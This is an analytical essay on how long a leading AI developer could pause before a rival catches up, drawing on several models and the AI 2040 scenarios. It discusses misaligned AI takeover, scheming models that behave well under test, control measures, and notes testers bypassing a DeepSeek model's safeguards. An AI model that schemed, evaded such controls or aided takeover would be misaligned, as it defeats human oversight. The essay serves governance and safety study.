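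The compute figures point to a smaller share. With Gan's numbers, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace when the two are compared at the same date and capability. Because of the diminishing returns, a follower would need just 1.7% of the leader's compute to do that. Most comparisons give China considerably more. Gan also works out cases in which a follower with the same six-month lag does more research of its own:

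| Own research, relative to the leader's | Compute this would take, relative to the leader's | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.7% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | about 7% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | about 18% | 41% | 7.6 months |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would fall between the last two rows and catch up in eight or nine months. This doesn't refute the 12-month estimate, because national totals are only a rough guide to what a single project can use, and research also needs talented people and good data. But a leader would be unwise to plan on the full 12 months.

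### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep a lead indefinitely, as long as its monthly progress, v, stays above a. Each month the gap grows by v and shrinks by a + d × the gap. The two balance when the gap is (v − a)/d, and the gap drifts towards that level wherever it starts.

The threshold is therefore the speed of the follower's own research. The follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least that fast, because diffusion alone can't get a follower past the model it is copying. In the 30-point example, if the leader slows from 5 points a month to 2, the gap shrinks towards 7.5 points but never closes. If the leader slows to half a point a month, the follower passes the leader after about 16 months.

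In Gan's full model, the leader needs to spend only about 0.86% of its compute on capability research to stay ahead, compared with 50% at full speed. The share is this low because Gan's follower does very little research of its own, and a stronger follower would raise it.

A leader that stays ahead by pacing still loses some of its ability to pause later. In the example, after a year at 2 points a month, the gap has fallen from 30 points to 12, and a leader that then stopped completely would have about seven months instead of 12. Gan finds that under the AI Futures Project's suggested rule of leaving 5% of compute for capability, the leader stays ahead throughout, but its catch-up time falls to as little as 4.5 months. A government that paces for a few years therefore can't assume it will still be able to pause for a year afterwards.

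### Why growing compute shortens the time

The simple formula assumes that the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. In the full model, that research accelerates because the follower keeps adding compute and its improving models help with the work. With Gan's fitted numbers, this acceleration shortens the catch-up time from nearly 16 months to 12.

Growing compute also explains how catch-up time can be shorter than the raw lead, which the simple formula doesn't allow. Suppose a follower is six months behind and copies nothing, and compute doubles every six months. If the follower has half the leader's compute today, it has what the leader had at the same level, so it can match the leader's earlier pace and draw level in six months. If it has as much compute as the leader, it covers the same ground with twice the compute the leader had, so it needs only 4.4 months.

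The later a follower breaks a joint pause, the faster it could catch up, because both countries can keep building data centres while their capabilities stay frozen. Gan finds that if the leader stayed paused, a follower that resumed work after one year would draw level in 8.6 months, and one that resumed after two years would do so in 5.7 months. Catch-up time falls more slowly than compute grows because extra compute speeds up the follower's own research but not its copying. The capability gap stays the same throughout the joint pause, so a government that watched only the gap would not notice that it had less time to respond to a breakout.

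### What could make the formula fail

The formula assumes that the gap closes smoothly, but theft could close it in a day. A follower that stole the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would draw level as soon as it had enough chips to run the copy. A less complete theft could close half the gap and still leave the leader most of its time. In the 30-point example, the follower makes up the first 15 points in under four months without any theft, so gaining those points at once by theft would still leave the leader more than eight months.

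Diffusion might also not fade as the gap closes. Gan's assumption that it will is plausible for techniques, since a follower will usually copy the easiest ones first. But Anthropic says that Chinese companies also use American models as tools in their own research, and that kind of help need not shrink. If the follower kept gaining 4 points a month from the leader's work until it drew level, it would catch up in six months instead of 12. Alternatively, diffusion could largely stop early, because a follower can't distil a model it can't access. If the leader kept its best systems private, the follower would have to close the last part of the gap almost entirely through its own research.

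A third problem is that Gan's follower never changes its plans in response to a pause. A government that saw its rival stop might pool its companies' compute. Based on the AI Futures Project's figures, a national project could have about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek had. With Gan's diminishing returns, that would make the follower's own research about three times as fast. In the 30-point example, the catch-up time would fall from 12 months to about six.

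### How errors in the lead carry through

For a given share of diffusion, catch-up time is proportional to the raw lead. If diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress, a four-month lead gives the leader about eight months before the follower catches up, and an eight-month lead gives about 16. Uncertainty about diffusion matters about as much as uncertainty about the lead. A four-month lead with 50% diffusion gives about five and a half months, while an eight-month lead with 90% diffusion gives about 20, and all of these values are plausible.

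People can also go wrong by changing one number without adjusting the others. Someone who accepts the estimate that catching up takes 12 months, and then learns that the lead is four months rather than six, has to either shorten that estimate or believe that 94% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If the lead is eight months, the 12-month estimate requires only 58% to come from diffusion.

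A leader would struggle to correct its estimate during the pause by watching how quickly the follower closed in. In the 30-point example, the gap after three months would be about 18 points if diffusion faded and 15 if it didn't. Tests like Epoch's could not detect that difference, because the leader covered 3 points in less than three weeks before the halt, and Epoch's interval for a single model can span about five months of progress. After five months, the gap would be about 12 points if diffusion faded and 5 if it didn't. That difference would still be hard to measure, and if diffusion hadn't faded, the leader would have only a month left before the follower caught up.

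## Is it sound to pause until the rival has caught up?

With a six-month raw lead, a leader might be able to pause for about four months to more than a year before its rival catches up. Whether it should pause depends on what it can achieve in that time and what happens afterwards. Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project bear on this question. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that AI would automate AI research in 2027. In one ending, the United States and China race and lose control, and in another there is a slowdown. Its successor, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and describes five ways the United States might respond as automation approaches, including Plan C, in which it uses up its lead.

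### The best case for burning the lead

Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who wrote *AI 2040* with four others, also wrote a rough roadmap, summarised in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, for a company in Plan C. They assume that the leading company will make sacrifices for safety and that a competitor, American or foreign, will overtake it in one to 12 months. An earlier version of the plan, in Greenblatt (2025), put the lead at two to nine months.

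Greenblatt and Larsen would have the company save most of its lead for a late pause, after its models have become capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research from people. Safety research should go faster when AI that capable does it, so a month's pause at that point should produce more of it than an earlier one would. In *AI 2040*'s racing scenario, AI speeds up AI software research 25-fold by mid-2030. If safety research sped up as much, a three-month pause would yield about six years of safety work at today's pace.

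During the pause, the company tests whether the models it already has could do serious damage if they tried. It looks for scheming, in which a model behaves well under test while secretly pursuing other goals, and it practises its methods on models it has deliberately made flawed. It also tests the models' judgement on research questions whose answers are hard to check. If all this goes well, the company hands over to the AIs, which then build their own successors and make the strategic decisions. The AIs will need time to do that carefully, so the company must keep part of its lead. If its catch-up time is 12 months, it must pause for less than 12 months.

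The six years of work may be worth much less than they sound. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to become the bottleneck, because the AIs would have to wait while people checked their research. They say an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their own plan, and they recommend the plan only for a company that can't get more time.

### How the authors rank it

*AI 2040* tells a less orderly story, as Hamamoto (2026) recounts in *What Is AI 2040?*. The president promises strong regulation and spends a year in talks with companies, China and other governments. The talks fail because China insists on checking compliance for itself and the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading American company, about to automate its research fully, grudgingly pauses. Its competitors catch up and China narrows the gap. The companies then tell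 the president that they can spend 20% of their compute on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and they go back to using AI to improve AI.

The authors refer readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the forerunner of Plan C. It ends well, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, compares it to a "hail mary pass", a desperate last attempt that shows success is possible in theory.

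The authors call Plan C better than racing "but still a bad plan". They doubt a few months would be enough, because they expect safety teams to be understaffed, hurried and overconfident about their results. They disagree about how bad the plan is. Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, put the chance of a misaligned takeover, in which AI with unintended goals seizes control, at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%.

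Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared the plans, assuming that the United States attempts each one from early 2029. The takeoff in his table runs from AI that automates programming to AI capable of taking over:

| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China agree on a verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% |
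| B | The United States sabotages China's programme and spends the longer lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C | The leading company burns some of its lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Lifland has little confidence in his exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than Plan D, yet he gives it a 15-point better chance of avoiding takeover. Plan C+ adds another five months or so and gains only 5 points. On his estimates, most of Plan C's benefit must therefore come from having a leader that takes safety seriously rather than from the short delay.

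The table leaves out Plan S, an indefinite halt, which the authors think might be better than Plan A. They still recommend Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done than if AI had continued to advance slowly. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that a longer halt gives a secret project more time to succeed. The authors consider Plan B significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S, even if the United States carries it out well, because of the risk of war.

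Five of the authors also estimated how likely each plan is to happen. All five thought Plan D the most likely, at 25% to 50%, and put Plan C at 10% to 20%. So someone who accepts the case against Plan C might still support it as the best improvement on racing that a company could make without government help.

### What a year's pause buys in Gan's model

In Gan's model, a longer pause works much better. Catastrophe occurs 80% of the time if both countries race, but 29% of the time if the leader stops for 12 months at the start of the takeoff and moves its capability compute into safety research. Both figures assume that the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from the other's AI, for instance by intervening to stop it. Without that assumption, the pause helps far less.

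Safety research during the pause accounts for most of the improvement. The pause raises safety's share of the leader's compute from 5% to 55%. With Gan's diminishing returns, researchers then learn slightly more than twice as fast. After a year, they know enough to make the leader's AI almost nine tenths less dangerous at any given capability and speed of development. If the leader pauses for a year but gives all its compute to customers, the chance of catastrophe is still 71%. If it never slows down but takes compute from customers to raise safety's share to 25%, the chance is 57%.

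The simplest way to enforce a pause is to require companies to spend all their compute on customers. In Gan's model, this rule loses most of the benefit.

Nobody has measured how much safer a year of research would make AI. Gan's figure comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause with the ordinary amount of safety research would do the same. The 29% estimate therefore depends on that judgement being right. It also conflicts less with Lifland's pessimism than it appears to, because his Plan C includes pauses as short as a month.

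In Gan's model, a 12-month pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months. The leader keeps adding chips during the pause and restarts with four times as much compute, which makes its research twice as fast. The takeoff then lasts about 11 months instead of 18. The faster takeoff adds no risk in the model, because the risk of training a stronger system depends on how much capability rises, not on how quickly. In reality, governments and safety teams would have less time to react at each stage after the restart. Mowshowitz reports that critics of Plan A raised a similar worry about stockpiled compute.

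Gan's leader also pauses until the follower has caught up, which uses up its entire lead, and Greenblatt and Larsen advise against that. After restarting, the leader pulls away easily because Gan's follower does so little research of its own. China probably does more, so it would stay closer after the restart, when the leader most needs time to be careful.

The other way to lengthen a pause is to slow the follower. If better security halved the rate of diffusion, Gan's leader could pause for 15.2 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, perhaps through export controls, would allow a pause of 13.5 months and lower the chance to 24%. These calculations leave out the cost of the measures and the follower's reaction to them.

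### Why some ways of slowing down make things worse

A country might expect any rule that makes its own AI safer to make the world safer too. In Gan's model, some rules have the opposite effect. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe, and whose AI causes it, when the follower races throughout:

| What the leader does | Total | Leader's AI | Follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
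| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |

Rounding explains why some rows don't add up exactly.

The risk ceiling slows development only when development is dangerous. It cuts the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the danger is concentrated near the end of the takeoff, so the leader slows down there while the follower keeps going and catches up when both countries' systems are most dangerous. In a full-speed race, the leader finishes while the follower is still far behind, so the follower's AI has little time to cause a catastrophe before the danger ends.

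Restricting companies to older models for their research fails for the same reason. AI speeds up research most near the end, so taking away the newest models delays the leader most at that stage. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project suggested versions of both rules in August 2026 as ways to pace American companies.

Fixed shares of compute do better because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff. But a leader can also go too slowly. If it cuts the share of compute it uses for capability from 5% to 0.85%, about the least that keeps it ahead, the total risk rises from 41% to 67%, and nearly all of that risk comes from the follower's AI.

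These results depend heavily on the assumption that the winner makes everyone safe, which gives the leader a strong reason to finish quickly. They also assume that the follower never becomes more cautious. Even so, a government choosing a pacing rule should consider where its rival will be when the rule takes effect, and rules that leave most of the delay to the end do worst on this criterion.

### When to spend the lead

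Greenblatt and Larsen would pause once AI can do safety research itself. In Gan's model, the leader does best to pause at the very start of the takeoff, when AI has only just automated machine-learning engineering. The timings differ partly because Gan assumes that safety research is equally productive whether the AI is weak or strong. Under that assumption, the leader gains nothing by waiting for better research assistants, and the systems used during an early pause are less dangerous. If stronger AI makes safety research much more productive, as Greenblatt and Larsen expect, that favours a later pause.

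The length of the takeoff matters too. When Gan doubles it to 36 months, the best time to pause moves from the start to nearly 15 months in. The pause also achieves less, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 87% to 49%.

Waiting is risky because the company might not safely reach the point where the pause is supposed to begin. Until then, it has to rely on control, meaning monitoring and restrictions that would stop an AI from doing serious harm even if it tried. If those methods stop working sooner, the company must either pause early or advance without them. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some extra danger to save time for the later work. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* points out that this makes sense only if the risk before the planned pause is fairly low compared with the risk afterwards, an assumption the roadmap doesn't state outright.

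They would slow down earlier if China depended mostly on leaked American models and algorithms. An early slowdown would then give up almost none of the American lead, because it would slow China too. American companies could slow to China's default pace and might never need to pause completely. A leader with a very large lead could also stop early and still have enough time to stop again later.

A company could also miss the right moment to pause. Greenblatt and Larsen predict that companies will make their models too capable too fast, while keeping people nominally in charge of work they can no longer follow. To pause late, a company would therefore have to recognise a threshold during the fastest part of the takeoff, when competitors are giving it the most reason to continue.

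### Letting the rival draw level

The leader in Plan C hopes to restart before its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh analyse a different strategy, in which the leader lets the rival catch up and both then advance slowly. They model two firms that care only about profit, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the better firm's AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any time. Pausing above the threshold doesn't remove this risk at once, because the systems that are already too capable still exist.

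Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader may first go some distance above the threshold, but then stops until either the threshold or its rival catches up. Once both firms are at the threshold, they advance at speed g and face no risk.

Whether this beats racing depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's lowers it. Profits then grow at α − β if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Suppose that being above the threshold always carries the same hazard, λ, and that firms discount future profits at a rate r. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the two policies are worth

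pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

times a firm's current annual profit. If g is 0.5, α − β is 0.2 and r is 0.3, pacing is worth 5. Racing is worth about 6.7 if the hazard is 0.05 a year, and 4 if it is 0.15. Pacing costs each firm 0.1 a year in slower growth and saves it the hazard, so both firms do at least as well by pacing when the hazard is 0.1 or more. In general, the break-even hazard is (1 − g)(α − β).

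This compares the payoffs when both firms pace with those when both race. It isn't the full equilibrium condition, because neither firm can make the other's choice. A firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without the benefit of a slower rival, which costs it (1 − g)α. If α is 0.4, that is 0.2 a year. The game then has three regions:

| Hazard with these numbers | General condition | Equilibrium |
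|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | λ between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.2 | λ above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but a leader facing a rival that will never slow down does better by racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival draws level and then races again ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced all along. The same slowdown leaves the leader better off if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, but the leader in Plan C doesn't expect its rival to do so.

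Fudenberg and Koh's model may understate the value of a temporary pause, because in it the safety threshold rises no faster when a firm stops. A leader that used the pause to do much more safety research, as Gan's leader does, would keep the benefit after the race resumed. The firms in the model also count only their own lost profits as harm from a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting wider losses would make pacing easier to sustain.

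If safety is already far behind the frontier, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much growth and still be exposed to danger while it waited. Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive because firms give up less speed by staying safe. In the worked example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the break-even hazard from 0.1 to 0.04.

Firms also need to know what their rivals are doing. If rivals can see a company's models only when it releases them, six months after building them, the company can race in secret for those six months. With g at 0.5, it gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress over a firm that keeps to the agreed pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to report on unreleased models.

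### Would the leader really restart?

A leader that promises to restart before it loses its lead has to be willing to do so when the time comes. Gan studies the same choice under an agreement to pause, where one country finds that the other has secretly resumed development. If the first country also restarts, it regains a share of control over the future, but it has to pay for development again and the race becomes more dangerous.

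In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to the country and full control is worth another 4. Restarting would give it half of that control, worth 2. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if only the rival advances and 40% if both do, so the country would have a 60% chance of enjoying that control, for an expected gain of 1.2. Development would cost 0.6, and the added 20-point risk of catastrophe would reduce the expected value of survival by 0.2. The gain exceeds the total cost of 0.8, so the country restarts.

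If the chance of catastrophe in a race were 80%, restarting would gain only 0.4, less than the development cost alone. Using the risks from the takeoff model, Gan finds that a leader would at first rather let its rival advance than race it. The threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, when racing is safe enough. A leader that pauses for fear of catastrophe may therefore be unwilling to restart unless safety research has reduced the risk enough. A rival that realised this would have more reason to keep racing.

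Under commercial pressure, the companies in Plan C restart when their competitors are catching up, whether or not they have finished the safety work. A government could set the restart date in advance, but only from an uncertain estimate of how long the rival needs to catch up. If the estimate were too long, the rival would pass the leader during the pause. If it were too short, the leader would restart earlier than necessary and lose months of safety research.

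Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a company that never restarts. It would let competitors overtake it, put everything into safety research and share the results with them. Greenblatt and Larsen call this "self immolation" and think chief executives are very unlikely to allow it, but find it quite plausible that people will look back on it as the obviously moral choice. The practical objection is that competitors may not manage to use the safety methods they receive. Greenblatt and Larsen take this seriously but warn that a company could easily use it as an excuse to keep competing.

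## If the aim is to avoid catastrophe, is the rival's lag the right measure?

A rival's catch-up time depends on its chips, its researchers and how much it can copy, while the time needed to make advanced AI safe depends on how hard the safety problems are. There is no reason to expect the two to match. A government that knows its rival needs 12 months to catch up knows how long it can pause before losing its lead, but not whether 12 months of safety work would be enough.

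### How long safety might take

Many of the people most worried about catastrophe think a delay would need to last years or, in the view of MIRI's governance team, even decades. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo argues for roughly a decade of slower development, partly to solve alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend. His group, the AI Futures Project, recommends a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. These are judgements by people who already favour long delays, and nobody can measure how much safety work remains. But a one-year pause would be enough only if the ten-year estimates were about ten times too long.

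The result of a pause depends heavily on how fast safety research goes. In Gan's model, each month of research removes a fixed share of the remaining danger, and a 12-month pause devoted to safety research removes about 89% of it. Slower research would change the result as follows:

| Speed of safety research | Cut in danger after 12 months | Pause needed for an 89% cut |
|---|---|---|
| As Gan assumes | 89% | 1 year |
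| Half as fast | 67% | 2 years |
| A tenth as fast | 20% | 10 years |

The rival still catches up after 12 months in every row. Even the bottom row may be optimistic, because the formula assumes steady progress. If safety depends on an insight that nobody has had yet, a year's work might achieve very little.

### Restarting with the rival alongside

A leader that pauses until its rival catches up also gives up the lead that would let it be careful afterwards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

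A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so it would expect to get about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s × (1 − e). It is content to let the leader win as long as

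s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader gains nothing by winning more easily, so it takes as much care as it can without giving the second team a reason to challenge it. Its safety is therefore Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, the same rule that Emery-Xu and colleagues find for two states that can see each other's capability.

If enmity is 1, a leader with a margin of 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. With a margin of 0.3, the chance is 70%. If the two teams are level and care at all who wins, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. Extra teams increase the danger because they tend to reduce the gap between the best two. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster averages 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

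In this model, pausing until the rival catches up is worthwhile only if research during the pause makes up for the lost margin. The leader with a margin of 0.6 has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster if it doesn't pause. After a pause it will take no precautions, so the research must have made AI more than 60% likely to be safe without precautions.

That overstates the problem in some ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the teams choose only once, but a leader with much more compute might soon pull away again. A leader could also restart early and keep part of its margin, as Greenblatt and Larsen recommend. And two evenly matched rivals might find it easier to agree to slow down together, which isn't possible in the model.

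Anthropic expects much the same effect in practice. If Chinese companies were level or close behind, it thinks American companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. This is one reason it wants the United States to lengthen its lead. But a longer lead only makes caution easier, and a company could use it to earn more money instead.

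### The follower's AI can still cause a catastrophe

A leader's pause does not make its rival's AI any safer. The estimate that a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% assumes that the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger for everyone. Gan also calculates what happens if it doesn't, so that each country's AI remains a danger until that country finishes:

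| | First to finish ends all danger | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader spends 5% of compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader spends 0.85% on capability and 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |

If the leader pauses for 12 months, the risk rises from 29% to 94%, and the whole increase comes from the follower's AI after the leader has finished its takeoff. By then the follower still has most of the dangerous part of its own takeoff ahead of it, and it has been learning about safety much more slowly than the leader. Even a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79% risk, because the follower eventually resumes with less safety knowledge.

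The second assumption also changes which policy is best. Spending only 0.85% of compute on capability is one of the worse options if the winner protects everyone, but it is the best of the five if the winner doesn't. At that pace, the two countries finish at almost the same time, and the follower has had nearly four years to work on safety.

Gan does not explain in detail how the winner would end the danger. A rival would have good reason to fear a country powerful enough to shut down its AI programme. MIRI's team rates the risk of war as high if the United States races to control AI development worldwide.

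Sharing safety research could reduce the danger without giving one country that power. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk by only five points, to 94%. The risk falls further, to 62%, if the follower learns about safety twice as fast as Gan otherwise assumes, or to 47% if it instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress on top of its own.

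Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies do less safety work. According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These results mostly concern disclosure and misuse, so they are weak evidence about whether a company could keep control of a much more capable system.

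### Compute that piles up during a pause

The longer a pause lasts, the faster AI could advance when it ends, because compute in Gan's model keeps doubling every six months. If the leader restarts at full speed, the model gives these results:

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Length of takeoff | Delay to the end of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | none |
| 1 year | 4× | 11 months | 5 months |
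| 2 years | 16× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 5 years | 1,024× | 1 month | 43 months |

After a five-year pause, people would have about a month to notice and respond to problems. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) includes this among the ways a pause could backfire. He warns that sudden progress could be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. If a pause lasted long enough for dangerous models to run on consumer hardware, governments might be unable to control them at all.

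The five-year figure is probably too extreme. Companies buy chips partly to train better models, so they would have less reason to buy them during a pause, and Gan's model leaves this out. A government could also limit how much compute companies use when they restart. After a one-year pause, a leader that put an eighth of its compute into capability research instead of half would resume at its original speed. But it would be reluctant to do so if an equally strong rival was restarting at full speed.

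### When the rival's victory is itself a catastrophe

Some people object to a pause because they fear the rival's victory as much as losing control of AI, so they consider any loss of the lead a serious harm. Anthropic calls Chinese leadership in AI "among the greatest threats to a successful transition" to very powerful AI. It argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this need. It also points out that if a Chinese company had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, China's government would have had first use of it. Even MIRI's team, which wants a halt, considers a stable worldwide authoritarian regime a catastrophe.

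Armstrong and colleagues' measure of enmity can show how this fear affects the best length for a pause. Suppose winning safely is worth 100 to the leader, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth 100 × (1 − e). The probabilities below are invented, with a longer pause making catastrophe less likely and the rival's victory more likely:

| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe | Chance the rival wins if there is no catastrophe | Value if e = 0.2 | Value if e = 1 | Value if e = 2 |
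|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 49 | 45 | 40 |
| 6 months | 35% | 20% | 62 | 52 | 39 |
| 12 months | 25% | 50% | 68 | 38 | 0 |
| 24 months | 15% | 90% | 70 | 9 | −68 |

A leader that wouldn't much mind losing (e = 0.2) does best with the longest pause. One that thinks losing is as bad as a catastrophe (e = 1) does best with a six-month pause, which raises its chance of survival from 50% to 65% and lowers its chance of winning if it survives only from 90% to 80%. In this example, not pausing is best only for a leader that would much prefer a catastrophe to defeat (e above about 1.9).

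Fear of the rival is a stronger argument against pausing if AI is less dangerous. If six months of safety work lowered the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 8%, and the rival's chances stayed the same, a leader with an e of 1 would get 81 by racing and 74 by pausing. Two people who agree about China can therefore disagree about a pause because they differ on how dangerous AI is or how much a few months of research would reduce the danger.

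### Stopping until AI is safe

MIRI's proposed Halt would last until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, regardless of the rival's lag. Governments would prepare for it by learning to monitor compute and control specialised chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four possible futures and rates only the Halt as low-risk for all three of loss of control, misuse and war. It rates the risk that the Halt would lock in bad values or institutions as medium. It also acknowledges that the Halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

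A Halt can succeed only if every country capable of building frontier AI takes part, or if the others can stop any country that doesn't. Researchers would also have to solve the safety problems without building more capable systems. Bostrom expects only moderate progress on safety before AGI is available, because researchers would not yet have the systems that matter most. Finally, someone would have to decide when the evidence of safety was good enough.

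The Halt also has to last as long as the research takes. *AI 2040* predicts that an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, would collapse within a decade or so. A halt that collapses after ten years is long enough if safety takes eight, but if safety takes 30, the race resumes with the work unfinished and much more compute available. The proposal removes the limit set by the rival's progress, but political support may impose another that has just as little to do with safety.

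### Counting the lives lost to delay

Bostrom considers the people who would die while waiting for superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Suppose the average person can expect to live another 40 years without it and 1,400 years with it. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold is 33%.

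Waiting can still be better than launching immediately, because safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the annual death rate is m₀ before launch (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400), and research reduces the risk of extinction at a continuous rate r. People alive today do best if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Above that level, another month of research saves more expected years of life than a month's delay costs. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delays are:

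| Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The rival's lag plays no part in this calculation. Three of these four cases call for a delay longer than the year or so that China might need to catch up, even though Bostrom's paper is known as an argument for haste.

The recommended pauses are shorter in his more detailed model, where safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes available because researchers can then study the real system. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is often 3.6 months or 1.3 years, the points at which he assumes progress slows. His advice to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly therefore depends on guesses about when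 the fast progress will end. If it lasted three years instead, a leader with a one-year lead would have to restart development before it ended.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who are already alive. If future generations also count, extinction is a far greater loss, and his own 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the new paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would use it to justify acceleration even though it sets aside most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for existing people may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth studying separately.

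Bostrom thinks a pause in which the leader uses up its lead is better than some other kinds of pause, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He sees that automatic end as protection against a temporary pause becoming permanent, but someone who thinks safety will take decades sees it as the plan's main defect.

### What a pause that is too short can still achieve

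A pause can be worthwhile even if it ends before the safety work is finished. In Gan's model, a leader that needed two years of safety research and got one would still have safer systems than before. How much the leader would benefit depends on what the follower does next and whether the leader shares what it has learned.

A short pause could also show whether a longer one is necessary. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous a system is launches after a year and a half, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. If safety tests are available, the average wait doubles to three years and the risk falls to 11.5%, because failed tests show which systems need more work. In another scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raise the risk, because good results show that further waiting is not worth it.

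A leader can respond to bad test results only if it has time left. If it has a twelve-month lead and its system fails safety tests in the eleventh month, it must either continue with a system it believes is dangerous or let the rival pass. Bostrom suggests that if the case for more caution were clear and strong enough, the rival might agree to stop too. The leader would have to convince the rival that the warning was genuine, probably by sharing its evidence.

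## What could keep a two-sided pause in force?

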